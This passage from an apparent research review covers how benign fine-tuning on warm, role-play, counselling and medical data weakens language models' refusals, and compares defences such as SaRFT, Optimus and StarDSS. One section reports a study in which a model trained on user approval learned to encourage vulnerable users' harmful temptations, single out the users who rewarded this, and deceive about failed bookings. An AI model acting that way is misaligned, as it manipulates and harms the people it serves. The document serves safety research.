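The remedy led to lower compliance than warm replies in all eight comparisons, and five of the differences were significant after correction. On the plain requests, compliance was lower by 8.00 points for Qwen, 8.33 for Mistral, 17.00 for SmolLM3 and 26.67 for Llama. This is the best result in the paper because it comes from data much like those a support service would use. But even with the remedy, Qwen's compliance with the plain requests was 15 points higher than before training, so the trained model was less safe on that test.

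The exact sizes are uncertain for two reasons. The untrained Qwen model scored 40.00%, 40.33% and 51.00% in the three experiments, even though its answers were generated without randomness. Something in the set-up must have changed, so comparisons between the experiments are unreliable. Cheung and Yang also list three random seeds for training, but every jailbreak rate is a whole number of prompts out of 300. Averages over three runs would rarely all come out that way, so each figure probably describes a single run.

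In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), three seeds of the same model and dataset differed in harmful compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. The 8-point benefits on Qwen and Mistral come from single runs and could easily be smaller or larger in another. The consistent direction of the benefit across four models is more convincing than its size on any one of them.

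The experiment also has no condition that uses MentalChat16K's original conversations. It shows that the remedy is better than rewriting the replies to be warm, but a provider would more often choose between applying the remedy and using the customer's data unchanged. Cheung and Yang did not compare the remedy with an established defence either. They suggest combining the remedy with methods that filter the training data, but did not test this.

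Their evidence about longer conversations is very thin. In a pilot, they ran 50 multi-turn attacks on one trained model from each condition. Three attacks (6%) succeeded without the remedy and one (2%) succeeded with it. In the example they print, the model with the remedy gave much the same general description in answer to each of five questions about a security tool, including the harmless ones. These answers gave the attacker nothing useful, but they would also have taught a user with an honest question very little.

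### Why the two studies disagree about refusals

Ibrahim and colleagues found almost no change in refusals, whereas Cheung and Yang found large changes in both directions. The two studies differed in nearly every condition.

| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Cheung and Yang |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | ShareGPT with warm replies, including refusals | Support conversations, or rewritten ShareGPT and MentalChat16K |
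| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.0002 |
| Adapter rank | 8 | 32 |
| Passes over the data | 2 | Up to 5 |
| Harmful prompts | AdvBench | 300 plain requests and 265 mixed prompts |
| Judge | GPT-4o | Refusal phrases |

(The settings in the left column are for the four models with released weights. OpenAI's service trained GPT-4o with settings of its own.)

The refusals in the training data are an obvious explanation. About a sixth of the conversations in the Oxford group's sample contained one, so training continued to reinforce refusal as the models became warmer. Conversations in which one person seeks comfort and another offers it presumably contain few or no refusals.

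This can't be the whole explanation. Cheung and Yang's second experiment copied the Oxford group's method for making warm replies and balanced the ShareGPT data by type of query, yet the jailbreak rate still rose by 9 points on Qwen and 14 on SmolLM3. A learning rate 20 times as high probably contributed, as did the choice of AdvBench, which is an easy test. Model size mattered too, because most of the models in the Nature study were much larger.

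The two studies are therefore compatible. A model trained with a gentle recipe and some refusals in the data can become warmer and still refuse blunt requests, while some models trained with a stronger recipe on real support conversations stop refusing many such requests. To find out how much each condition matters, someone would have to train the same models on ESConv with both recipes and apply both tests.

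### Harm to the person seeking support

A support chatbot can do serious harm even if it refuses every request for dangerous instructions. It might encourage someone to start drinking again, and none of the refusal tests above would detect this.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) showed how training could produce such a chatbot. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on approval from simulated users. In each round, the model replied to users, a second language model produced their reactions, and training made well-received replies more likely and badly received ones less likely. In the therapy setting, the users described a temptation, such as taking drugs or stealing, and some of them approved when the chatbot encouraged them to act on it.

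The model learned to encourage them within a few rounds. When only 2% of the users rewarded encouragement, it learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and behaved well with everyone else. A harmful pattern can therefore affect a small group of people and leave the average almost unchanged. The users were simulated and the model is now old, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

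In the first of two kinds of mitigation, Williams and colleagues mixed general safety data into every round of training. Even when this made up as much as 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only a little. But the trained models scored better on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which made the problem harder to notice.

They then tested four versions of a filter that used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy setting, the filter caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still learned to be harmful from the borderline ones that remained. In the travel-booking setting, the model trained on filtered data no longer lied about failed bookings, but learned to talk users out of booking instead.

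Mixing in safety data is also used as a defence against harmful fine-tuning, and it reduced harm in Hsiung and colleagues' tests. Its failure in Williams and colleagues' experiment is a warning for counselling services, but the experiment didn't directly test that defence. Williams and colleagues rewarded the model over repeated rounds for harmful replies it produced itself, whereas a customer's dataset is fixed. Their safety data also covered general requests, and might have worked better if it had included people asking for encouragement to harm themselves.

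Two newer studies judged safety within support conversations. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to reason better about what other people think and feel. Some of its conversational skills improved, but its safety and ethics ratings in support tasks fell significantly. GPT models improved on all the ratings in the same tasks. The result suggests that better social skills don't guarantee safer support, and the base model again made a large difference.

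*PsychoSafe* (2026) trained a model on refusals that acknowledge the person's situation and refer them to help. Safety improved on requests like those in the training data, but improvement on other requests was limited. The study measured how well the refusals followed principles of supportive communication, and does not claim to have shown that users are safer. These refusals could serve as safety examples for a counselling dataset, because Eiras and colleagues found that safety examples worked much better when they matched the format of the customer's data.

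### No established defence has been tested on counselling data

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested Vaccine, Lisa, Booster or any similar defence on a model fine-tuned with counselling data. This is the central gap in the evidence. The undefended score is known roughly for two support datasets and four small models, but the defended score S(D; B, …) isn't known for any established defence, so nobody can calculate a benefit E(B).

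Researchers have come fairly close to testing defences on warm, empathetic or counselling dialogue. *Antibody* compares its defence with Vaccine, Booster and Lisa, and uses general questions from AlpacaEval. *Safe LoRA* (2024) reports results on dialogue summaries and Alpaca. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) re-tested Safe LoRA on Alpaca and four sets of questions with checkable answers. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) adapts methods that help a model learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. *SC-LoRA* (2025) chooses a starting point for the adapter that should leave safety behaviour unchanged.

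| Evaluation | Ordinary training data | Closest to a support conversation |
|---|---|---|
| *Antibody* | SST2, AG News, GSM8K, AlpacaEval | Answers to general questions |
| *Safe LoRA* | Dialogue summaries, Alpaca | Summaries of conversations |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Alpaca, GSM8K, ARC, Science10k, BoolQ | Answers to general instructions |
| *Unforgotten Safety* | GSM8K, SST2, code | None |
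| *SC-LoRA* | SAMSum | Summaries of conversations |
| Asif and Amiri | GSM8K, MedQA, OpenOrca | Answers to general instructions |

Some of these results are encouraging. Asif and Amiri found that ordinary training on OpenOrca substantially weakened refusals and that their defence largely prevented this. Models trained with SC-LoRA on SAMSum, a dataset of everyday chats and their summaries, lost almost no safety. But this result might not carry over to counselling dialogue. SC-LoRA sets up the adapter using the difference between the model's internal activity on 256 of the customer's examples and its activity on 256 harmful questions and refusals. Summaries of everyday chats have little in common with harmful questions, but support conversations about self-harm may be much harder to separate from them.

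Cheung and Yang's remedy doesn't fill the gap, because it changes the training data B but not the training method. The remedy's benefit is S(∅; B, …) − S(∅; B′, …), where B is the data with warm replies and B′ is the data with the full remedy. A provider would need the customer's permission to rewrite the conversations, and the users in the rewritten conversations would be less agreeable than the customer's real ones. Established defences leave the customer's data unchanged or give some examples less weight.

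The missing tests would require few resources by the field's standards. ESConv is public, and Cheung and Yang ran all their training and testing on a single GPU in an estimated 400 to 500 hours. Some of the most useful runs would include no harmful examples. Fine-tuning on ESConv without such examples raised Qwen's jailbreak rate by 15 points, and Lisa appeared to make models less safe when Hossain and colleagues tested it without them on other data.

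## Defences built for role-play and open-domain chat

Some researchers have developed defences on conversational data from the start. SaRFT protects models trained to play fictional characters, and Optimus protects chatbots trained on casual conversation. Neither evaluation includes counselling data, but the SaRFT tests cover five established defences, including Vaccine and Safe LoRA, and provide direct evidence of how those defences perform on data other than film reviews and maths problems.

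### The cost of playing a character

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct separately on each of the 95 English-language characters in RoleBench, a dataset that pairs instructions with answers in a character's voice. On average, the role-play score, which measures word overlap with reference answers, rose from 19.62 to 27.32, and the refusal rate on AdvBench's harmful requests fell from 98.46% to 74.78%. This is a large drop for such an easy test, and the training data contained no deliberately harmful examples.

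The damage depended heavily on the character. After training, the model playing Freddy Krueger, the horror-film murderer, refused 23.5% of harmful requests. The rate was 44.7% for Gaston, the villain of Disney's *Beauty and the Beast*, 88.9% for Stephen Hawking and 94.0% for a character called Queen Catherine. All the models had the same starting point and data format, so this 70-point range is probably due mostly to what the characters say.

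Part of the range may come from the judge, GPT-4o, which checked only whether an answer explicitly rejected the question. In one printed example, a user asks what would happen if they gave their mother bleach to drink. The original model explains that it could kill her, which is a good answer but not a refusal. The model trained to play Gaston jokes about it. This judge could give both answers the same mark.

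### How SaRFT works

SaRFT, short for Safety-Aware Role-Play Fine-Tuning, first picks out the training examples most likely to weaken safety. It runs the original model with two different system prompts. One describes the character. The other adds instructions to be flattering and dishonest and to ignore moral and legal limits. For an example with input x and answer y, SaRFT computes

s_role = log [π_role(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

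s_unsafe = log [π_unsafe(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where π_role and π_unsafe give the probability of the answer under each prompt, and π_ref gives its probability without a system prompt. If s_unsafe is larger, the example joins a risky set, D_h. Since π_ref appears in both scores, it cancels out, and an example is risky whenever its answer is more probable under the unsafe prompt than under the role prompt. Both probabilities belong to the same answer, so long answers are at no particular disadvantage, as they can be in *Antibody*'s comparison with a stock refusal.

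Training then minimises

L = L_CE + λ L_KL

where L_CE is the ordinary training error on all the data, including the risky set. L_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. SaRFT computes it only on D_h, and λ sets its strength.

Most of the benefit seems to come from this penalty rather than from the choice of examples. When Zhao and colleagues trained all of Llama 3's weights, the average refusal rate on three benchmarks was 72.97% without a defence and 87.08% with SaRFT. Replacing D_h with a random set of the same size gave a rate of 82.86%, which is about 70% of the gain. Selecting the examples carefully added the other 4 points and raised the role-play score from 25.64 to 26.91. This is mildly encouraging for other kinds of data, because the penalty would work the same way on data without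 characters.

The choice of λ is a weakness of SaRFT. Zhao and colleagues set it separately for each combination of ten characters, three models and two training methods, and in 30 of the 60 combinations they set it to zero. The formula then reduces to ordinary fine-tuning, so the average gain must come from the other 30. A provider would have to find a suitable value for each customer. If the researchers chose the values by looking at the test results, the comparison with other defences unfairly favours SaRFT.

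### Established defences on role-play data

The comparison covers the same ten characters, of whom four are mostly good, four are mostly bad and two are hard to classify. Besides Vaccine, Safe LoRA and SafeInstr, it includes SEAL, which uses trusted safety data to rank the customer's examples and favour the safer ones, and SPPFT, which freezes the layers that matter most for safety. The table shows each defence's benefit E, which here is the rise in average refusal rate over undefended training.

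| Percentage points | Llama 3, all weights | Qwen 2.5, all weights | Gemma 2, all weights | Llama 3, LoRA | Qwen 2.5, LoRA | Gemma 2, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeInstr | +3.8 | +1.4 | −3.7 | +3.3 | −2.1 | −0.8 |
| Vaccine | +1.5 | −8.9 | −19.8 | +9.5 | +8.7 | +5.7 |
| SEAL | +0.9 | +0.2 | −0.5 | +10.4 | +8.2 | +11.6 |
| SPPFT | +5.2 | +1.0 | −1.2 | −1.1 | −0.7 | +0.6 |
| Safe LoRA | – | – | – | +1.6 | +2.1 | +3.3 |
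| SaRFT | +14.1 | +10.7 | +3.7 | +10.2 | +10.0 | +11.3 |

(The paper's average for Vaccine on Llama 3 with LoRA doesn't match the three benchmark results beside it, so the table uses their mean. Safe LoRA works only with LoRA.)

Vaccine's effect on safety depended on the training method. When the researchers trained all the weights, Vaccine left Qwen and Gemma less safe than training without a defence did. With LoRA, it made all three models safer, but they learned much less of their roles. Gemma's role-play score was 19.60, compared with 29.44 without a defence and 19.91 before any training, so fine-tuning with Vaccine had not improved its role-play.

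SafeInstr made little difference, far less than it had on dialogue summaries. The two experiments differ in several ways, but one reason may be the format mismatch that Eiras and colleagues identified, since ordinary safety examples presumably aren't written in the voice of a character like Freddy Krueger.

SaRFT had the largest benefit in four of the six columns. SEAL was slightly ahead on Llama and Gemma with LoRA, but its role-play scores were somewhat lower (26.25 on Gemma, against 28.01 for SaRFT), and it needs safety data, which SaRFT does not. These are averages over ten characters with no error bars, so differences of a point or two mean little. Zhao and colleagues also tried ROSE, which doesn't change the weights. As the model writes its answer, ROSE suppresses words that an unsafe prompt would make more likely. It raised Llama 3's refusal rate to 94.48%, compared with 87.08% for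 SaRFT, but reduced the role-play score from 26.62 to 23.67.

For a provider that trains all the weights, no established defence gained more than about 5 points on any model. This gives little evidence that success on the usual benchmarks carries over, at least to this kind of data.

### Optimus and its healing replies

*Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, that a chatbot may learn insulting or callous replies from the conversations it trains on. The paper states that preserving the base model's own safety is not a goal, so a chatbot could do well in its tests and still comply with most of the harmful requests in AdvBench.

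Optimus has four steps:

1. A classifier flags toxic exchanges in the training data. Any classifier will do. The researchers' own version shows each exchange to Llama-2-Chat and asks whether it is safe to continue, and flags the exchange if "no" is at least as likely as "yes".
2. A "healing" reply replaces each flagged reply. This can be a stock phrase ("I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say") or an empathetic reply that Llama-2-Chat writes to fit the conversation.
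3. The provider fine-tunes the model on the repaired data.
4. The provider trains the model further to prefer the healing replies to the toxic ones.

The last step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. It looks for the model π that maximises

E [ log σ( β log [π(y_h | x) / π_ref(y_h | x)] − β log [π(y_t | x) / π_ref(y_t | x)] ) ]

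Here x is the conversation so far, y_h is the healing reply and y_t is the toxic reply it replaced. E is the average over all such triples (x, y_h, y_t), not the benefit of a defence. π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives reply y to conversation x, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model after step 3. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. β is a positive constant, usually 0.3 in these experiments.

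At the start, π and π_ref are identical, so both logarithms are zero and σ is 0.5. Suppose training doubles the probability of the healing reply and halves that of the toxic one. With β = 0.3, the expression inside σ becomes 0.3 × (log 2 + log 2) ≈ 0.42, and σ rises to about 0.60. With a smaller β, the model must move further from π_ref to get the same increase. In one test, lowering β from 0.3 to 0.1 reduced toxic replies from 10.9% to 7.5%, but made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary replies.

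Toxic examples that the classifier misses stay in the fine-tuning data and never enter the preference pairs. The pairs are meant to teach the model a general preference.

### Results with good and bad classifiers

The ordinary data came from PersonaChat, in which pairs of crowdworkers chat while playing assigned personas. Cheruvu and colleagues mixed in two sets of toxic exchanges. One made up 30% of the training data and contained openly offensive replies. The other made up 10% and contained replies that are harmful only in context. The latter replies agree with a toxic remark, express a biased opinion, or overlook signs of the user's distress, such as a hint of self-harm ("risk ignorance"). Both sets are also conversations, so their format doesn't distinguish them from the ordinary data.

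The contextual set came from DiaSafety, a dataset that Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *On the Safety of Conversational Models*. They found that it easily fooled existing safety detectors. After training on the contextual set without a defence, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave toxic replies to 59.6% of toxic test contexts. When the training data had no toxic examples, the rate was 13.1%, which served as the target.

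| Toxic replies, contextual set (%) | Llama-2-Chat as classifier | OpenAI's moderation tool | Google's Perspective tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove flagged exchanges | 44.1 | 53.0 | 51.7 |
| Replace them with healing replies written to fit | 7.6 | 19.5 | 16.9 |
| Healing replies and DPO | 3.2 | 9.7 | 7.7 |

Filtering helped little, even with the best classifier. Healing replies made by far the largest difference, and DPO brought the two commercial tools within the target. On the offensive set, the full method met the target in five of six versions. The exception was OpenAI's tool with fitted replies, where 15.4% of replies were toxic, above the target of 8.8%.

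The defences did worse than average on risk ignorance, the category closest to counselling, in which a chatbot overlooks the user's distress. OpenAI's tool caught only 36.5% of these examples, and Perspective caught 19.7%. With Perspective, fitted healing replies and DPO, the chatbot still overlooked distress in 19.0% of the relevant test contexts, compared with rates of 4.2% for biased opinions and 3.0% for agreement with toxic remarks. The overall rate was 7.7%, so a provider that looked only at that figure would miss how often the chatbot still overlooked distress.

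Cheruvu and colleagues also report that Optimus works even when the classifier's recall, the share of toxic examples it finds, falls by up to 85%. They lowered recall to 15% for one category at a time. When the classifier missed most biased opinions, 13.6% of all replies were toxic, close to the target. But when it missed most cases of agreement with toxic remarks, the largest category, 46% were toxic. Optimus can therefore tolerate a classifier that misses most of a category only if that category is a small enough part of the toxic data.

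When the blind spot was risk ignorance, the overall rate was 9.8%. Based on the category figures, risk ignorance makes up about 27% of the test contexts, so the rate within that category could be as high as about 36%. A counselling service would need to see the category rate separately.

All these rates depend on a classifier that the researchers trained to avoid false alarms. It found only about 60% of the toxic examples in testing, so the true rates are probably higher. The researchers also added healing replies to its training data, presumably as harmless examples, so it may be less likely to flag any reply that sounds kind.

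They measured conversation quality on 1,000 harmless contexts with three automatic scores and no human raters. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts the real next reply, Fréchet BERT distance compares the distribution of its replies with that of real ones, and GRADE rates how well a reply follows from the context. Quality changed little on the contextual set. With the Llama classifier and fitted replies, for instance, perplexity was 6.11 with Optimus and 5.83 without it. None of the scores measures whether a reply would help someone who is upset.

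Optimus also makes every customer's training take longer. For 22,000 examples, the full method took about 4.1 hours on two data-centre GPUs, compared with 1.2 hours for ordinary fine-tuning.

### The comparison with StarDSS

Cheruvu and colleagues compared Optimus with only one other defence that changes the training itself, StarDSS. They left out Vaccine, Booster and Lisa, so their results don't show how those methods transfer.

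StarDSS comes from Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning*. It is based on the observation that a single answer can contain both safe and unsafe parts. A guardrail model, which is a classifier trained to detect unsafe text, reads the answer a few tokens at a time. The training loss for token t is

V_t × CE_t + (1 − V_t) × λ × KL_t

where V_t is the guardrail's probability that the answer is safe up to that point, CE_t is the ordinary training error and KL_t measures the distance from the original model. The model learns normally from text that the guardrail considers safe and stays close to its original behaviour elsewhere.

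In its developers' tests, StarDSS did very well against openly harmful data. After training only on harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave safe answers to 3.27% of AdvBench prompts without the defence and 99.81% with it. After the developers trained a much smaller Llama model on harmful multi-turn conversations, 32.12% of its answers were safe without StarDSS and 88.46% with it, so the method can work on dialogue.

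On the contextual set in Cheruvu and colleagues' tests, however, 54.3% of replies were toxic with StarDSS, barely fewer than the 59.6% without it. They blame the guardrail, which struggled to recognise this kind of toxicity. The theory behind StarDSS allows for such a failure. Peng and colleagues prove that

harm after training ≤ harm before training + √(2ε) + δ

where ε is the average KL distance between the trained and original models, and δ is the guardrail's worst-case miss rate. If the guardrail misses most of the harmful text, δ is close to 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

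But missed examples can't explain everything that went wrong. One training run failed to converge, and the reported perplexity was about 229, compared with less than 6 for undefended training. If the guardrail had rated all the text as safe, V_t would have been 1 throughout, and training would have been ordinary fine-tuning with a normal perplexity. Cheruvu and colleagues suggest that the reweighting and the KL term may have worked against each other. Whatever the cause, a model this badly damaged is weak evidence of how StarDSS would perform after a successful run.

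How well simple filtering works may also depend on the kind of harmful data. Peng and colleagues trained the smaller Llama model on openly harmful examples after removing those that a guardrail flagged. The guardrail missed only 3% of the harmful examples, and 79.23% of the model's answers to AdvBench were safe afterwards. In Cheruvu and colleagues' tests, filtering left around half of the replies toxic. The experiments use different models and measures, but a filter that catches bomb-making instructions may be of little use against cold replies to people in distress.

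### Moving from characters and small talk to counselling

The harmful examples in Optimus are bad replies inside ordinary-looking conversations. Any evaluation for counselling should copy this, because harm would most likely enter a support service's records in the same way.

Optimus could cause problems on a support dataset, where its classifier might flag a good reply about self-harm because of the subject. Step 2 would then replace the counsellor's words with a language model's, and step 4 would train the chatbot to avoid what the counsellor had written. The Llama-2-Chat classifier wrongly flagged only about 3% of PersonaChat exchanges, but those are light conversations between strangers. Before using Optimus, a provider would need to measure how often the classifier flags good replies to people in crisis.

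SaRFT treats the character's personality as the main source of risk. A counsellor is a kind character, but Cheung and Yang's results with EmpatheticDialogues suggest that a model trained to play one could lose more safety than we might expect from Zhao and colleagues' results. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether SaRFT would work in healthcare. SaRFT's unsafe prompt would probably need rewriting, because a reply can miss a hint that someone is suicidal without being dishonest or disrespectful.

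Someone talking to a film villain usually wants entertainment, but someone seeking support may be vulnerable and may act on the advice. Harm can also build up over a conversation. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as AI companions, with a second model playing a user who pressed for a harmful reply. The share of unsafe conversations rose from 9.80% after one turn to 28.14% after seven. Of the seven-turn conversations that became unsafe, 84% did so after the first reply. The main tests of SaRFT and Optimus judge one reply at a time, so they would miss most such failures.

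Models sometimes become safer as a conversation gets longer. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models with an assigned persona at first complied with more harmful requests than models without one, and also refused more harmless requests. As the conversation went on, the models with personas refused more of the harmful requests. A single-turn test could therefore overstate or understate a model's safety.

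Toxicity is also only one of the harms that matter in these relationships. Liao and colleagues tested two guardrails, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, on examples of companions that disregarded, controlled, manipulated or were unfaithful to the user. Both scored 0 out of 100 on all four. On self-harm and suicide, Llama Guard 3 scored 15 and Qwen3Guard scored 0. A guardrail had to name the right category to score, so these results somewhat exaggerate the failure, and the conversations were synthetic. Even so, StarDSS with such a guardrail would probably do little to stop a chatbot from learning manipulative replies.

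Liao and colleagues improved detection by fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 on failures from their own benchmark, which raised its average score on the four relationship categories from zero to 56. The fine-tuned model also did better than the original on two datasets of real companion conversations. A guardrail trained on failures in support conversations might similarly improve Optimus or StarDSS, but training it would first require examples of those failures that clinicians had checked.

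## Audits of models fine-tuned to give medical and other advice

A convincing test of a defence would use the kinds of data that people fine-tune on, but nobody knows the full range of those data. Hosted services keep their customers' uploads private, so the best evidence comes from public repositories. Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, collected the descriptions of 834,963 models on Hugging Face, the largest such repository, and found usable settings files for 49,982 adapters, about 96% of which used LoRA. The table lists the training datasets that the descriptions named most often.

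| Dataset | Content | Adapters naming it |
|---|---|---|
| tweet_eval | Tweets to label | 432 |
| UltraFeedback | Better and worse answers to the same prompt | 257 |
| AG News | News items to sort by topic | 138 |
| UltraChat | Conversations with an assistant | 124 |
| GLUE | A set of language tests that includes SST2 | 67 |

The list gives some support to the standard test tasks, since AG News is third and SST2 is part of GLUE. But the five datasets together account for at most about 2% of the adapters. Many developers leave the training data field blank, and a company that trained on its own records has no public dataset to name. The count also gives a practice exercise the same weight as a model with thousands of users. Catalogues of datasets are similarly limited, because they show what is available but not what customers upload. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and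 Video* (2024), for example, traces 3,717 text datasets for training language models after pretraining.

*The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* tested chat models with up to 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 5,000 pairs of real customer support messages from a booking service. The models gave strong refusals to 42.6% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench before fine-tuning and to less than 10% afterwards. The damage was worst when the messages still contained personal information. Counselling records are full of such information, but ESConv contains no sensitive personal details, so a test on ESConv could understate the damage from fine-tuning on a real service's records.

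### Medical models and their parents

Several groups have audited medical models by comparing them with the general models they came from. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is based on 67 guidelines from the Japan Medical Association. Language models wrote harmful questions for each guideline, and the researchers kept those that at least two of five other models refused. They then built conversations that move gradually from a harmless question to a harmful request. The final test has 2,345 three-turn conversations in Japanese. Two language models rate every answer from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest).

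The test covered six medical models but included the parent models of only two. Qwen3-8B scored 5.60 and its medical descendant, II-Medical-8B, scored 4.50. In the 32-billion-parameter pair, the parent scored 6.40 and the medical model 4.85. II-Medical-8B gave at least one answer rated 2 or lower, which counts as a complete failure to refuse, in about 85% of conversations. The figure was 92% in an English version of the test, so the original test's language doesn't explain the result.

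Three people also rated 327 of the answers, and their combined ratings differed from the models' ratings by 1.51 points on average. That is about as large as the gaps between parent and child, but random errors should mostly cancel out over thousands of answers. A greater weakness is that both pairs come from one developer, so the gaps may reflect that developer's methods rather than medical training in general.

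A larger comparison, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026), found no consistent effect. It had models control a simulated robot in a patient's room and gave them 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response violated medical ethics. Seven of the 14 medical models had a lower violation rate than their general counterparts. On average, the medical models' rate was 3.4 percentage points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

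That average combines results that differed between developers. The UltraMedical models were safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. Google's MedGemma was less safe than its counterpart at 4 billion parameters and safer at 27 billion. Many of the 14 came from the Llama family, in which every model tested had a violation rate above 60%, which limited how much fine-tuning could raise the rate in some pairs. A robot's action plan is also a different kind of output from advice to a patient, so a model could do badly on one and well on the other.

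Nakao and Takemoto also tested a defence that adds a reminder to the prompt to behave responsibly. In the 17 models with the highest violation rates, it lowered the average rate only from 90.1% to 84.6%. It also raised the smaller MedGemma's refusals of harmless instructions from 7.0% to 96.3%, although refusals changed only modestly in most other models. A provider would therefore have to check even this defence on each fine-tuned model.

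In *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026) analysed 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones. They found that models often improved on some safety tests and got worse on others. An audit that relies on one test can therefore mislead.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the medical data. In the notation used earlier, an audit compares S for the parent with S for the child, but the ordinary data B and the training recipe R have both changed. The developer may have started from the raw base model instead of the chat model that the auditors used for comparison, added its own safety training at the end, or even used a defence. Developers often don't disclose these details, so an audit can show that a particular medical model is unsafe without showing why.

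### Training on different subjects with one recipe

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by fine-tuning the models themselves. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, using SafeTune, their toolkit for measuring and repairing damage to safety. (SafeTune is different from SafeTuneBed, the 2025 toolkit that TamperBench grew out of.) They trained four models with LoRA for one pass over each dataset, and averaged the refusal rate over seven safety benchmarks. None of the datasets was intentionally harmful.

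| Change in refusal rate (points) | Maths | Code | Dolly | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3 4B | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Fine-tuning on maths data did little damage to the safety of any of the four models. On the larger Llama model, medical data did more than eight times as much damage as maths data. These are single runs, and differences in dataset size or answer length could explain part of the gap. Even so, the table is good evidence that a model's safety after training on GSM8K is a poor guide to its safety after training on medical or legal data.

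The averages also hide large differences between benchmarks. After medical training, the larger Llama model refused 79.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench.

Taraghi and colleagues found much less difference between kinds of data. They fine-tuned 235 models on conversations and 96 on code, and matched comparisons between the two showed no significant difference in safety. They used conservative settings for the coding runs, which may have left less damage to compare. The base model and the training method mattered more. Gemma lost the most safety, and Llama was fairly stable. Methods that train only an artificial prompt and leave the model's weights unchanged weakened safety more often than LoRA.

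The subject of a dataset may also matter less than the form of its answers. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) trained three small models on healthcare, legal and finance data, with three random seeds for each combination. Legal training raised the share of HarmBench requests that Llama 3.2 1B failed to refuse by only 1.7 percentage points, to 10.2%. In Seth and colleagues' tests, legal training cut the average refusal rate of the 3-billion-parameter version by 35.9 points. The two studies used different benchmarks, but the form of the training data may also have contributed to the difference. Paramkusham's legal tasks were choosing a court's ruling from five options and finding clauses in contracts. Both have definite answers, and such tasks did little damage in Eiras and colleagues' experiments.

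The healthcare data in the same study were exam questions and questions about medical research. Fine-tuning on them raised Gemma 2 2B's failure rate from 1.5% to 11.8% and lowered its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, from 53.1% to 46.2%. Llama 3.2 1B's failure rate rose from 8.5% to 13.3%. The third model, TinyLlama, refused none of the requests before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning could not reduce its refusals.

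### When safety data make a model less safe

Paramkusham also tested three ways to preserve safety, and none of them made the two safety-trained models refuse more. One, a form of direct preference optimisation, had almost no effect because the model barely learned to tell better answers from worse ones. Another, safety replay, mixed general preference data into the customer's data. On Gemma 2 with healthcare data, it raised the failure rate from 11.8% to about 56%.

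This is probably because most of the preferred answers in this "safety" data were ordinary helpful replies and few were refusals. Training Gemma 2 on such answers alone raised its failure rate from 1.5% to 24.5%. The third method, which trained a separate safety adapter on the same kind of answers and merged it with the customer's, left the failure rate almost unchanged. Safety replay resembles SafeInstr, which helped in Hsiung and colleagues' tests, so a provider that uses this kind of defence should check that its safety examples contain refusals.

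Results with safety replay also varied greatly between seeds. For Gemma 2 fine-tuned on finance data, the three runs had failure rates of 2.0%, 15.0% and 69.5%. A provider that did only the first run would have thought the defence was harmless.

The first version of the paper reported that Llama 3.2 failed to refuse 70.2% of requests after legal training. The program that searched for refusal phrases had missed those written with curly apostrophes, and correcting it lowered the rate to 10.2%.

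### Repairing a medical assistant

Seth and colleagues' medical case study is closer to a real product. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors, then tried three repairs that change the finished model's weights. The simplest, Task Arithmetic, computes

θ_repaired = θ_tuned + α (θ_aligned − θ_base)

where θ_base is the original chat model and θ_aligned is the same model after extra safety training. The bracket is a list of weight changes meant to represent safety, and α sets how much of it to add. RESTA also adds a safety vector, and SafeMerge adjusts the weights layer by layer, depending on how well each layer still matches the safety directions.

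| Percentage | HarmBench refusals | AdvBench refusals | Accuracy on medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 87.0 | 96.0 | 52.5 |
| After fine-tuning | 57.5 | 81.5 | 50.6 |
| Task Arithmetic, α = 0.2 | 72.0 | 86.5 | 50.0 |
| RESTA, α = 0.3 | 60.0 | 76.5 | 46.5 |
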